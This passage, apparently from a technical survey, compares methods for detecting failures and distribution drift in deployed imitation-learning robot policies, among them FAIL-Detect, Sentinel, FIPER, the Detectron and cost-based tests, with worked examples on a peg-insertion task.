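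Ablett and colleagues' argument for the rule also fails in states that the policy visits too often. They reason that an ideal discriminator would never attribute an expert's action to the policy, but in these states it would. Suppose r(s) = 8 for tilted parts, and the policy straightens the part in 40% of those steps, compared with 80% for the demonstrators. The joint ratio for straightening is then 8 × 0.4/0.8 = 4, so FIRE would count the correct action as a sign of failure.

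The policy that the discriminator compares with the expert keeps changing, as in adversarial training. The expert's data change too, because the corrections come mostly from places where the policy got into trouble. Accumulating corrections lower the estimated ratio in those places, which might be one reason more data did not reliably help. FIRE is evidence that a discriminator's output carries some information about failure. It doesn't show how a calibrated ratio for a fixed policy would perform, or what would happen on a real robot whose surroundings change.

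*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about GAIL discriminators. It trained a GAIL policy to play a table game with a peg and a ball. The policy mostly hovered near the centre and played only slightly better than a cloned one, but the discriminator distinguished it from the expert with just 55–60% accuracy. A developer relying on that figure would have concluded that the policy behaved much like the expert. The training procedure deliberately limited the discriminator, which may partly explain the low accuracy. The discriminator responded to the distance between peg and ball, which matters in the game, but it may have distinguished the policy from the expert by the size of their movements alone.

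### Scoring a single observation

A *one-class detector* learns only from normal data and scores how unusual a new input is. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the detector scores a short window of recent observations and actions and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. Such a detector can therefore stop the arm during its first deployed episode, before there are enough deployed states to train a density-ratio classifier.

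The two signals also measure different things, because a one-class score based on density depends only on d_demo, the denominator of the ratio. Suppose the arm hesitates above the peg, so that "part just above the rim" rises from 20% of the demonstrated steps to 60% of the deployed ones. The ratio is 3, but the one-class detector doesn't flag the change because every observation is ordinary. If an unusual grip makes up 0.01% of steps in both collections, the ratio is 1, but the one-class score is high whenever the grip occurs.

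### The nine scores in FAIL-Detect

FAIL-Detect is a monitor that requires no examples of failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tried nine scores in it:

| Score | Input | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | A flow network turns the observation into unusually large noise |
| logpO | Observation | The observation has low density under the same network |
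| RND | Observation and actions | A network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network |
| CFM | Observation | The path from observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | Observation | It is unclear which of 64 clusters the observation belongs to |
| DER | Observation and actions | A model is uncertain about the right action |
| PCA-kmeans | Observation | The observation is far from all 64 cluster centres |
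| SPARC | Actions | The planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | Actions | Successive plans disagree |

In *random network distillation* (RND), one network has fixed random weights, and a second network is trained to reproduce its outputs on normal data. The second network's errors are usually larger on unfamiliar inputs because it wasn't trained on them.

The new logpZO score uses a flow network trained to output approximately Z − O at any point on the line between an observation O and a randomly drawn noise vector Z. For a new observation, the monitor takes a single step in the direction the network gives to get an estimate Ẑ of the noise, and uses the squared length of Ẑ as the score. Xu and colleagues explain that Ẑ should resemble ordinary noise when the observation is familiar but have an improbable length when it is unfamiliar.

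In its one-step form, though, the score works more like the prediction error in RND than like a density. The network starts at O, which carries no information about which Z was drawn, so its best output is the average of Z − O, which is −O. An ideal network would therefore give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation, whether common or rare. That may be fine for an alarm, but a developer shouldn't use the score as an estimate of d_demo when calculating a ratio.

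### A threshold that changes during the episode

Scores often rise and fall in the course of a normal episode, for example when the part touches the peg. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a conformal threshold that varies over time. In its simplest form, the calibration has four steps:

1. Average the score at each time step over one group of successful rollouts.
2. For each rollout in a second group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average at any step.
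3. Find the value h that 95% of these largest deviations stay below.
4. In deployment, sound the alarm when the score exceeds the average for the current step by more than h.

Suppose the average is 2 at step 50 and 6 at step 150, and h is 3. The threshold is then 5 at step 50 and 9 at step 150, so a score of 8 sets off the alarm at step 50 but not at step 150. A constant threshold would have to be about 9 and would miss the deviation at step 50.

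The second step uses the largest deviation in the whole rollout, so at most about 5% of new successful rollouts should raise a false alarm at any point if conditions have not changed. That still allows about 50 false alarms in 1,000 successful episodes, whereas a martingale alarm limits the chance of raising any false alarm across all of them.

The 5% guarantee also requires at least 19 rollouts in the second group, because a new normal rollout has a 1/(n + 1) chance of deviating more than all n of them. For one of the hardware tasks, Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 18, so even a threshold at the largest observed deviation could not guarantee 5%.

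*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) criticises FAIL-Detect for assuming that the policy keeps the same timing as the demonstrations. If the arm pauses and so touches the peg at step 200 instead of step 150, FAIL-Detect compares its score with the average for a different phase of the task.

### How well did FAIL-Detect work?

Xu and colleagues used four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame. They changed the conditions by raising the camera 10 cm partway through the episode, which reduced one policy's success rate at assembling the frame from 77% to 53%. For that type of policy, each task had 1,000 test rollouts under normal conditions and 2,000 for the camera-change tests.

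In the hardware tests, two robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The researchers pulled at the towel, crumpled it and put a spatula beside it, or supplied a green cleaning cloth although the demonstrations contained only white and grey ones. Each test had 20 or 50 rollouts.

*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of failed rollouts that set off the alarm and the share of successful rollouts that don't. A monitor that always or never sounds the alarm scores 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware.

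These averages overstate the method's performance because the best score is chosen after the results are known. Suppose seven scores all have a true balanced accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each on 25 failed and 25 successful rollouts. The measured values would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If their errors were independent, the highest of the seven would average about 79%. In practice the effect is smaller, because all the scores are computed on the same rollouts and their errors are correlated. With thousands of simulated rollouts, chance matters much less, but the best score still differs between settings, and a developer has to choose one in advance.

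The logpZO score is the most natural choice. In 16 comparisons of accuracy in simulation, it ranked in the top three 11 times and first 9 or 10 times (the paper gives both numbers). RND ranked in the top three 10 times but first only twice. On hardware, logpZO ranked first in 7 of 12 comparisons.

Half of these comparisons use a "weighted accuracy", which may favour scores that raise alarms often. As printed, the formula weights the detection of failures by the share of rollouts that *succeed*. One policy moved the can successfully in 98% of normal rollouts, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would get a weighted accuracy of 98%. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO did particularly well on this measure, while RND did well on balanced accuracy.

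In some of the hardware test sets, only two of the 20 rollouts failed, so detecting or missing a single failure changed the balanced accuracy by 25 points.

A threshold calibrated under normal conditions worked well in simulation even after the camera moved. On hardware, most scores became less accurate when the objects or their starting arrangement changed, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout. Xu and colleagues point out that these rollouts were often slow or jerky, so an alarm was perhaps appropriate. Recalibrating on successful rollouts from the new conditions helped, but a developer can do this only after noticing the change and collecting the rollouts.

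They also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A density-ratio classifier could do the same.

### Sentinel: inconsistent plans and stalled progress

The STAC score comes from Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) present in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. The score is for policies that sample actions from a learned distribution and plan several steps ahead. Suppose the policy plans 16 actions, carries out 8, and plans again. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one then cover the same period. If they differ a lot, the policy may be switching from one course of action to another.

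Two plans can differ by chance, for instance when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. STAC therefore samples many plans at each point, up to 256 in the tests by Xu and colleagues, and measures the distance between the old and new distributions. It adds up these distances over the episode and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set using successful rollouts.

STAC can't detect a policy that confidently does the wrong thing or stands still. For those failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the episode so far, a description of the task, and the time limit. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for an erratic one.

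On a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC was 96% accurate over normal and changed scenes combined. Simpler scores based on the policy's training loss or on reconstructing its actions reached 94–95%. Three detectors that compared images or policy features with normal ones caught nearly all the failures, but they also flagged every successful rollout in changed scenes, up from at most 5% in normal scenes.

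In tests where the policy mostly failed by stalling or drifting off, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In the box task, when the vision-language model received a single image instead of video, it classified every rollout as a failure.

Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed rollouts. STAC detected eight of the failures and the vision-language model nine. Combined, they detected all ten and raised one false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise concludes that a hierarchy of specialised detectors allows earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector.

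Later tests were less favourable to STAC. Xu and colleagues found that on the square-nut task it raised an alarm after 352 steps on average, although a successful rollout took only 151. This is probably related to its running total, which grows throughout the episode. Failed episodes usually run until the time limit, so a high total may indicate little more than that the robot is taking too long, which a timer could detect. With a threshold that varied over time, the average alarm came after 119 steps, and weighted accuracy rose from 38% to 76%.

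### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

FIPER raises an alarm only when its scores for scene unfamiliarity and action uncertainty are both high. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and that uncertain actions may be harmless in a familiar one, but that the combination usually indicates a problem.

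The first score is RND applied to the policy's own features. The second measures the *entropy* of the planned actions, meaning how widely they are spread over distinct options. Suppose the policy generates 32 plans, and 16 pass an obstacle closely on the left and 16 on the right. The plans form two equally likely groups, so the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 go to different places, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance might be larger in the first case, although the policy has two clear options there and seems to have none in the second.

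FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so a single odd image rarely sets off the alarm. In three simulated and two real tasks, most test rollouts took place in changed scenes. The choice of threshold made a large difference:

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Average time of the alarm, as a share of the maximum episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
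| Both scores high, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either score high, more sensitive threshold | Almost 100% | 5% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues present the second row as their main result, with a balanced accuracy of 78%. Their proof of a limit on false alarms covers the conformal band rather than that row's threshold. The band has the same balanced accuracy but detects failures later. It also raised an alarm on 16% of successful rollouts, although the intended limits were between 1% and 10%. The proof assumes the same conditions as during calibration, so this result doesn't contradict it.

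If failures are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes fail and the rates in the second row apply. The monitor would detect about 46 failures and stop about 330 successful episodes, so about one alarm in eight would correspond to an actual failure. The false-alarm rate would presumably be lower in unchanged scenes, but a developer would have to measure it.

Römer and colleagues also tested the older scores. Balanced accuracy averaged 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC, but both varied greatly by task. STAC scored 88% on chair pushing and 48%, no better than guessing, on block sorting. The logpZO score achieved 92% on chair pushing and 55% on pushing a T-shaped object into position. FIPER ranged from 66% to 96%. For every method, they chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the same five tasks, so all these figures are probably somewhat too high.

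On the task with the T-shaped object, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of over 90% for STAC, but Römer and colleagues got 71% with rollouts from the same source. One likely reason is that Römer and colleagues summed the distances over a recent window instead of the whole episode. In a separate comparison, they found that summing over the whole episode can be more accurate but detects failures much later.

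### Monitors for vision-language-action models

*Vision-language-action models* are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input, so one policy can attempt many tasks. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, calculates a failure score from such a policy's internal features and compares it with a time-varying threshold. It is trained on both successful and failed rollouts, and the score is meant to carry over to tasks with no recorded failures.

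Several monitors from 2026 follow the same approach. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates the detector on deliberately altered examples to make it more robust when conditions change. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins, using fewer labels. It sets its threshold using successful rollouts from the detector's training tasks, so the false-alarm limit may not hold on a new task.

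*VLA-FAIL* (2026) requires no failure data. Its first score measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those in the training data, and its second compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. Unlike STAC, it uses only the plans the policy already generates, so it adds little computation. But some policies, such as OpenVLA, generate one action at a time, so there is no overlap to compare.

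Identifying the type of failure seems to be harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a small classifier on the policy's features to do this. On one set of tasks, one version of the classifier was right 39% of the time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, compared with 14% for random guessing. On a real robot, it reached 57% on familiar tasks. On new ones, the classifier's three versions scored between 13% and 22%, while guessing would give 20%. A developer therefore couldn't rely on it to diagnose a failure on a task the robot has never tried.

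Failure labels can be very useful on a task that a robot repeats many times. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, trained a cloned policy together with an estimate of its chance of success from each state. In more than 2,000 real attempts to open latched doors, the monitor detected 81% of the failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, combined a failure classifier with a model that predicts the results of future actions, and updated both with data from a robot working alongside a person.

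Some robots can collect failures quickly. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a robot reset itself and recorded about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours, though they still see the need to collect failures as an obstacle to using the method widely. Collecting them would be much harder with a surgical robot, or with a part that breaks when the arm drops it.

### How the families compare

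| Family | Data needed | Delay | What it can miss | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio classifier, refitted on each window | Reference states and a batch of unlabelled deployed states | Until the window is full, often many episodes | A single failure, or wrong actions in states that remain equally common | Training a classifier for each window |
| Expert-policy discriminator (FIRE) | Demonstrations, policy rollouts and human feedback | Several seconds in the tests | Brief or sudden failures | One small network at each step, with regular retraining |
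| One-class scores (logpZO, RND) | Successful demonstrations or rollouts | One observation or a short window | Failures that look familiar, or familiar states that become too common | About 0.04 seconds per step for logpZO |
| Action consistency or entropy (STAC, FIPER's second score) | Successful rollouts for the threshold, and a policy that generates varied plans | A few steps, or much longer with a running total | Confident mistakes and stalled robots | 30 to 256 sampled plans per step; 1.45 seconds for STAC in one test |
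| Vision-language check (in Sentinel) | A task description and video | About 14 seconds per answer | Brief or subtle errors | A large model, usually on a remote server |
| Supervised failure predictors (SAFE, Gokmen and colleagues) | Successful and failed rollouts with labels | One or a few steps | New kinds of failure | Usually a small network on the policy's features |

A classifier trained in advance or a martingale alarm doesn't have to wait for a full window. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) reports detecting a change in a free-flyer's environment in about 18 time steps, compared with 58 for an older method. But the alarm only means the distribution has changed, and the robot may still perform well.

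FAIL-Detect, FIPER and Sentinel don't test a density-ratio classifier, so their results don't show whether one would do better or worse than the detectors they do test. They also judge each episode separately, which largely misses a density ratio's main strength, detecting changes in how often a behavior occurs. A ratio can show, for example, that the arm now hesitates above the peg three times as often as it used to, even if every episode still succeeds. The tests mostly use separate rollouts with a sudden change or an altered scene, so they provide little evidence of how much warning a ratio would give. A fair comparison would need many consecutive episodes in which a fault gradually develops, with a record of when the failures begin.

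## Does drift in the states mean that the policy is failing?

Drift in the states doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is failing. Drift here means that the density ratio of deployed states to those in the validation rollouts has moved away from 1. A policy can visit new states and still do its job, or fail in states it has visited all along, so the developer needs to define failure separately from drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises a model's average loss above the normal level by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose 2% of the peg robot's episodes failed when the developer approved the policy, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The policy is then failing if more than 4% of episodes fail.

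| | Failure rate stays near 2% | Failure rate rises above 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **States drift** | Someone puts a green mat under the peg, and the policy ignores it | Worn gripper pads triple the share of tilted parts |
| **States do not drift** | Nothing has changed | Parts now have to go on the other way up |

Density-ratio monitors work best when drift and failure occur together. If the share of tilted parts rises from 4% to 12% and the failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, the developer can use the density ratio of 3 for tilted parts to find the source of the added failures.

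With the green mat, a classifier can separate old images from new ones perfectly, so the alarm goes off whether or not the policy is failing. Similarly, some of FAIL-Detect's scores flagged nearly every successful rollout on real robots after the objects changed.

When the goal changes, the policy keeps placing parts the old way up, so the ratio stays at 1 while every episode fails. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, call this a reward shift and distinguish it from a shift in the states. A policy can also take a wrong action in a familiar state without any change of goal. If a new batch of parts has to click into place and the images look the same as before, the policy will let go too early. (The stalled robots that Sentinel caught are a borderline case, because every image is familiar but the robot spends too much time in the same few states.)

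If nothing has changed, the monitor should stay silent, but 2% of episodes still fail.

### Hiding harmless drift

Drift can harm one part of a policy without harming another. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trained a simulated robot to pick up a red block and put it in a bowl, with one network choosing where to pick and another where to place. The 300 demonstrations came in three groups of 100, each with slightly different table and bowl colours. In the test, the table and bowl were much greener. The picking network still worked well because it only had to find the red block. The placing network, which had been almost perfect on the training colours, did much worse.

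Majumdar also ran a betting detector on the demonstrations in the order they were recorded. Its stake rose sharply soon after the first colour change, for both the raw images and the placing network's features. A developer responsible for the picking network would have had no reason to act on this alarm.

Majumdar then retrained the placing network with a penalty on the detector's stake. The network had to predict the right position from features in which the detector could find no change. This removed the signal, and the retrained network reliably placed the block in the greener scenes.

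A monitor run on such features would ignore the green mat, but it could also miss a change in colour that matters. Suppose the factory later starts using blue bowls for rejects and green ones for good parts. A network that has learned to ignore blue and green would put blocks in the wrong bowl, and its features would look the same as before. Running the monitor on raw images instead would raise an alarm for every new mat. Because such features can only hide differences, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. It is weaker still if the monitor uses the detector from training, because the features were optimised to prevent that detector from finding differences. Majumdar notes that a different detector might still find the shift.

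What a policy should ignore depends on the task, so unlabelled data alone cannot determine it. Peng and colleagues give the example of a household robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs that encounters a glass one. Whether the glass matters depends on whether the owner considers the object a mug or a cup. In their method, the owner gives one demonstration in the scene where the robot failed. An algorithm then searches for the smallest visual change that would have made the policy act as the owner did, and the owner says whether that detail should affect the task.

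### The Detectron's disagreement test

Another approach is to look for drift that makes the model's answers unreliable. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs, the training data do not determine which answer is right. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron:

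1. Collect a small batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment.
2. Train a new classifier to fit the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on the batch. The weights are such that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right.
3. Remove the inputs on which the new classifier disagrees, and train another on the rest. After at most five classifiers, record the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.
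4. Do the same for 100 batches of ordinary held-out data. Raise the alarm if the share for the deployed batch is higher than for 95% of the ordinary ones.

A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts that were known to harm the models. The table gives the percentage of deployed batches that raised an alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs:

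| Shift | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Classifier two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97, 100, 96 | 97, 100, 100 | 11, 59, 59 |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 24, 57, 82 | 45, 88, 100 | 15, 51, 98 |
| A newly collected set of similar photographs | 37, 54, 83 | 35, 56, 92 | 3, 4, 4 |

On the tissue images, the Detectron's lead over the two-sample test was largest with ten inputs. On the photographs, its lead grew with batch size, because the two-sample test hardly ever raised an alarm at any size. With 50 heart patients, the two-sample test did better than the disagreement version of the Detectron.

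All three shifts were harmful, so these results show that the Detectron finds harmful shifts quickly, but not whether it ignores harmless ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that earlier disagreement tests offer no guarantee against alarms on harmless shifts. Their method, D3M, gives such a guarantee under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. It samples alternative predictions from a probabilistic last layer, so it needs no retraining or access to the training data after deployment.

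Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts deaths in hospital within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. The patients' data shifted but the model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups, performance clearly dropped and all the methods detected it.

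D3M was erratic on small batches. With 20 heart patients, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. The comparison with the Detectron also seems unfairly favorable to D3M. Nguyen and colleagues state a false-alarm level of 10%, but their figures for the Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. The figures also come from the Detectron's disagreement version, which is the weaker one.

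To use the Detectron on the peg robot, a developer would need the original demonstrations and a policy that chooses among a few distinct actions. Ginsberg and colleagues leave continuous outputs, such as motor commands, to future work. The test also assumes covariate shift, in which the states change but the correct action in each state does not, so it would not detect the order to place parts the other way up. And if a part can go round an obstacle on either side, two good policies may disagree without either being wrong.

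The result also depends on the type of model. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) illustrates this with an example in which a quadratic curve separates the points and there are two shifted groups, one near the training data and one far away. Linear classifiers that fit the training data can't disagree about either group. Quadratic ones can disagree only about the far group, and more flexible ones can disagree about both. A very flexible policy network might therefore make harmless drift look harmful.

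### Testing the cost of failure directly

If the robot can tell whether it succeeded, the developer can test for failure without looking at the states at all. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, developed tests of this kind. They train the policy by a method that also gives an upper bound on its average cost in the training conditions, where each episode costs between 0 and 1. After n episodes in new conditions, let τ be the amount by which the average cost exceeds this bound. If the new conditions were no harder than the old ones, the probability of such a high average would be at most

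exp(−2nτ²).

Suppose the bound is 0.1 and three of four attempts fail, so that τ = 0.65. The probability is then at most 0.034, which is low enough for an alarm at the 5% level. (The bound itself holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%.)

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs and then gave it bowls. Their cost-based tests detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. They also trained a drone to avoid obstacles and tested it in a new layout that was no harder. Two standard detectors that use the network's output scores raised an alarm on 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based tests did so on 0.1%.

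A cost-based test can also detect failure that the policy's inputs don't show. The drone's policy received a single depth image, which contains no information about wind. When Farid and colleagues turned a fan up to about 5 metres per second, the drone flew closer to the obstacles and the tests raised an alarm. But after ten real flights through narrower gaps, the confidence was only 81%, short of the 95% required.

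The drawback is that the robot has to fail, or come close, before the developer learns anything. Small changes also take a long time to detect. With a bound of 0.1 and a failure rate of 20%, τ is about 0.1, and the alarm takes roughly 150 episodes to trigger. If the policy's normal failure rate is 2%, a rise to 8% would stay below the bound and should not trigger it however long the robot runs.

When a person has to judge each outcome, labels are scarce. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number needed by combining them with predictions from another model. Suppose a vision-language model classifies 6% of 1,000 episodes as failures. A person reviews 100 other episodes and counts eight failures, while the model classifies six of those 100 as failures. The model's rate is 2 points too low on the reviewed episodes, so the corrected estimate is 8%. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate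 the model's predictions are, provided that the labelled and unlabelled episodes are independent draws from the same conditions. Methods that use no labels need assumptions about the model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult to check.

Their alarm uses the average failure rate since deployment began, so it reacts slowly to late changes. If the rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 34 days to pass 4%, even without an allowance for noise.

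Combining a test of the inputs with one that uses correct answers can help identify the cause of an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) runs a main monitor, which uses correct answers, alongside a second that responds only to changes in the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift. If only the main monitor does, the correct response to the inputs has probably changed, for example because parts now have to be fitted the other way up.

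### Ranking drift by expected damage

A developer who has demonstrations but no deployment labels can still estimate which drift matters most. By the reweighting identity, drift changes the policy's action error rate by E_demo[(r − 1) · loss], where r is now the ratio to the demonstrations. Each group of states contributes its deployed share minus its demonstrated share, multiplied by the policy's error there on held-out demonstrations. Here are some invented figures for the peg task:

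| States | Demonstrated share | Deployed share | r | Held-out error | Change in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual grip | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 1% | +0.02 |
| Part tilted on the rim | 0.5% | 4% | 8 | 20% | +0.70 |
| Part just above the rim | 5% | 20% | 4 | 0.5% | +0.08 |
| Part on the floor | 0% | 1% | Infinite | Unknown | 0 to +1 |
| Everything else | 94.4% | 73% | 0.77 | 0.5% | −0.11 |

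The unusual grip has the highest finite ratio but does the least damage, because the policy handles it well. Tilted parts account for almost all the measurable damage. A developer who can record only one kind of extra demonstration should therefore choose tilted parts, unless the floor turns out to cause more damage.

The ranking doesn't work for the part on the floor, because without demonstrations the developer can't measure held-out error. The drift there could add as much as one percentage point, more than all the other groups together. The developer can find out how much it adds only if someone provides the correct actions for some of those states.

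Rare states are almost as difficult. In 10,000 held-out steps, the unusual grip appears about ten times, which is far too few to measure an error of 1%. Even if the policy got all ten right and the steps were independent, its true error could be as high as 26%, and the damage could be 0.5 points instead of 0.02.

The ranking also treats all wrong actions alike. A wrong movement above the rim may waste a second, while one during a tilt may break the part. The developer can multiply each group's contribution by a weight for how hard it typically is to recover from a mistake there. But if the goal has changed, the whole ranking is out of date, because the held-out errors were measured against the actions that were correct for the old goal.

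### What is an alarm worth?

Even a correct warning is useful only if someone can act on it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) judge failure monitors by whether the intervention after an alarm helps. They ran two vision-language-action policies on simulated tasks, saved the simulator and policy states at regular intervals, and restarted from these points more than 128,000 times to see what different interventions would have achieved.

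Many failures could no longer be recovered. For one policy, only 14 of 66 failed episodes contained a saved point from which continuing had at least a 50% estimated chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and moved back, raised the number to 34. But on a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

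Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot was worth it. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful episode. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. It detected 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so each early stop saved 87 steps on average, which reduced the penalty by about 0.09. A false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have finished. With 13.7% of episodes failing, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that stopped every failing episode at the first step would break even at a rate of only 2.0–3.3%, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

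The monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but in the 15 comparisons of harm, none did better than never intervening. This is partly because every failure in the study was a timeout, so episode length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. A timer that stopped the robot at step 168 did less harm than the progress monitor.

These results depend heavily on the costs. No simulated failure broke anything, so stopping early saved only time. Weakened policies failed more often, and on these a monitor similar to SAFE did reduce the cost in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of episodes failed.

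Failures on a working production line are probably much rarer. Suppose 2% of the peg robot's episodes fail, and a monitor detects 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, 20 fail and 16 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 980 successful episodes, 49 also trigger one. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, correspond to real failures.

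Whether that is good enough depends on how much time the stops save and waste. With 49 false alarms for 16 true ones, stopping a failing episode has to save about three times as much time as an unnecessary stop wastes. If an unnecessary stop takes one minute and the failing arm would have timed out 20 seconds later, the developer is better off without the monitor. If the arm would have broken a part that takes 20 minutes to replace, the monitor is worth having, as long as the alarm comes before the part breaks.

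An alarm about drift over many episodes usually calls for an inspection, which need not interrupt the robot. The developer could review the last 100 episodes and count the failures. Five or more failures would occur about 5% of the time at the normal failure rate of 2%, and about 72% of the time at a rate of 6%. The developer could therefore often distinguish the worn gripper pads from the green mat. The review would also reveal the parts that are the wrong way up, but only if something other than drift had prompted it.
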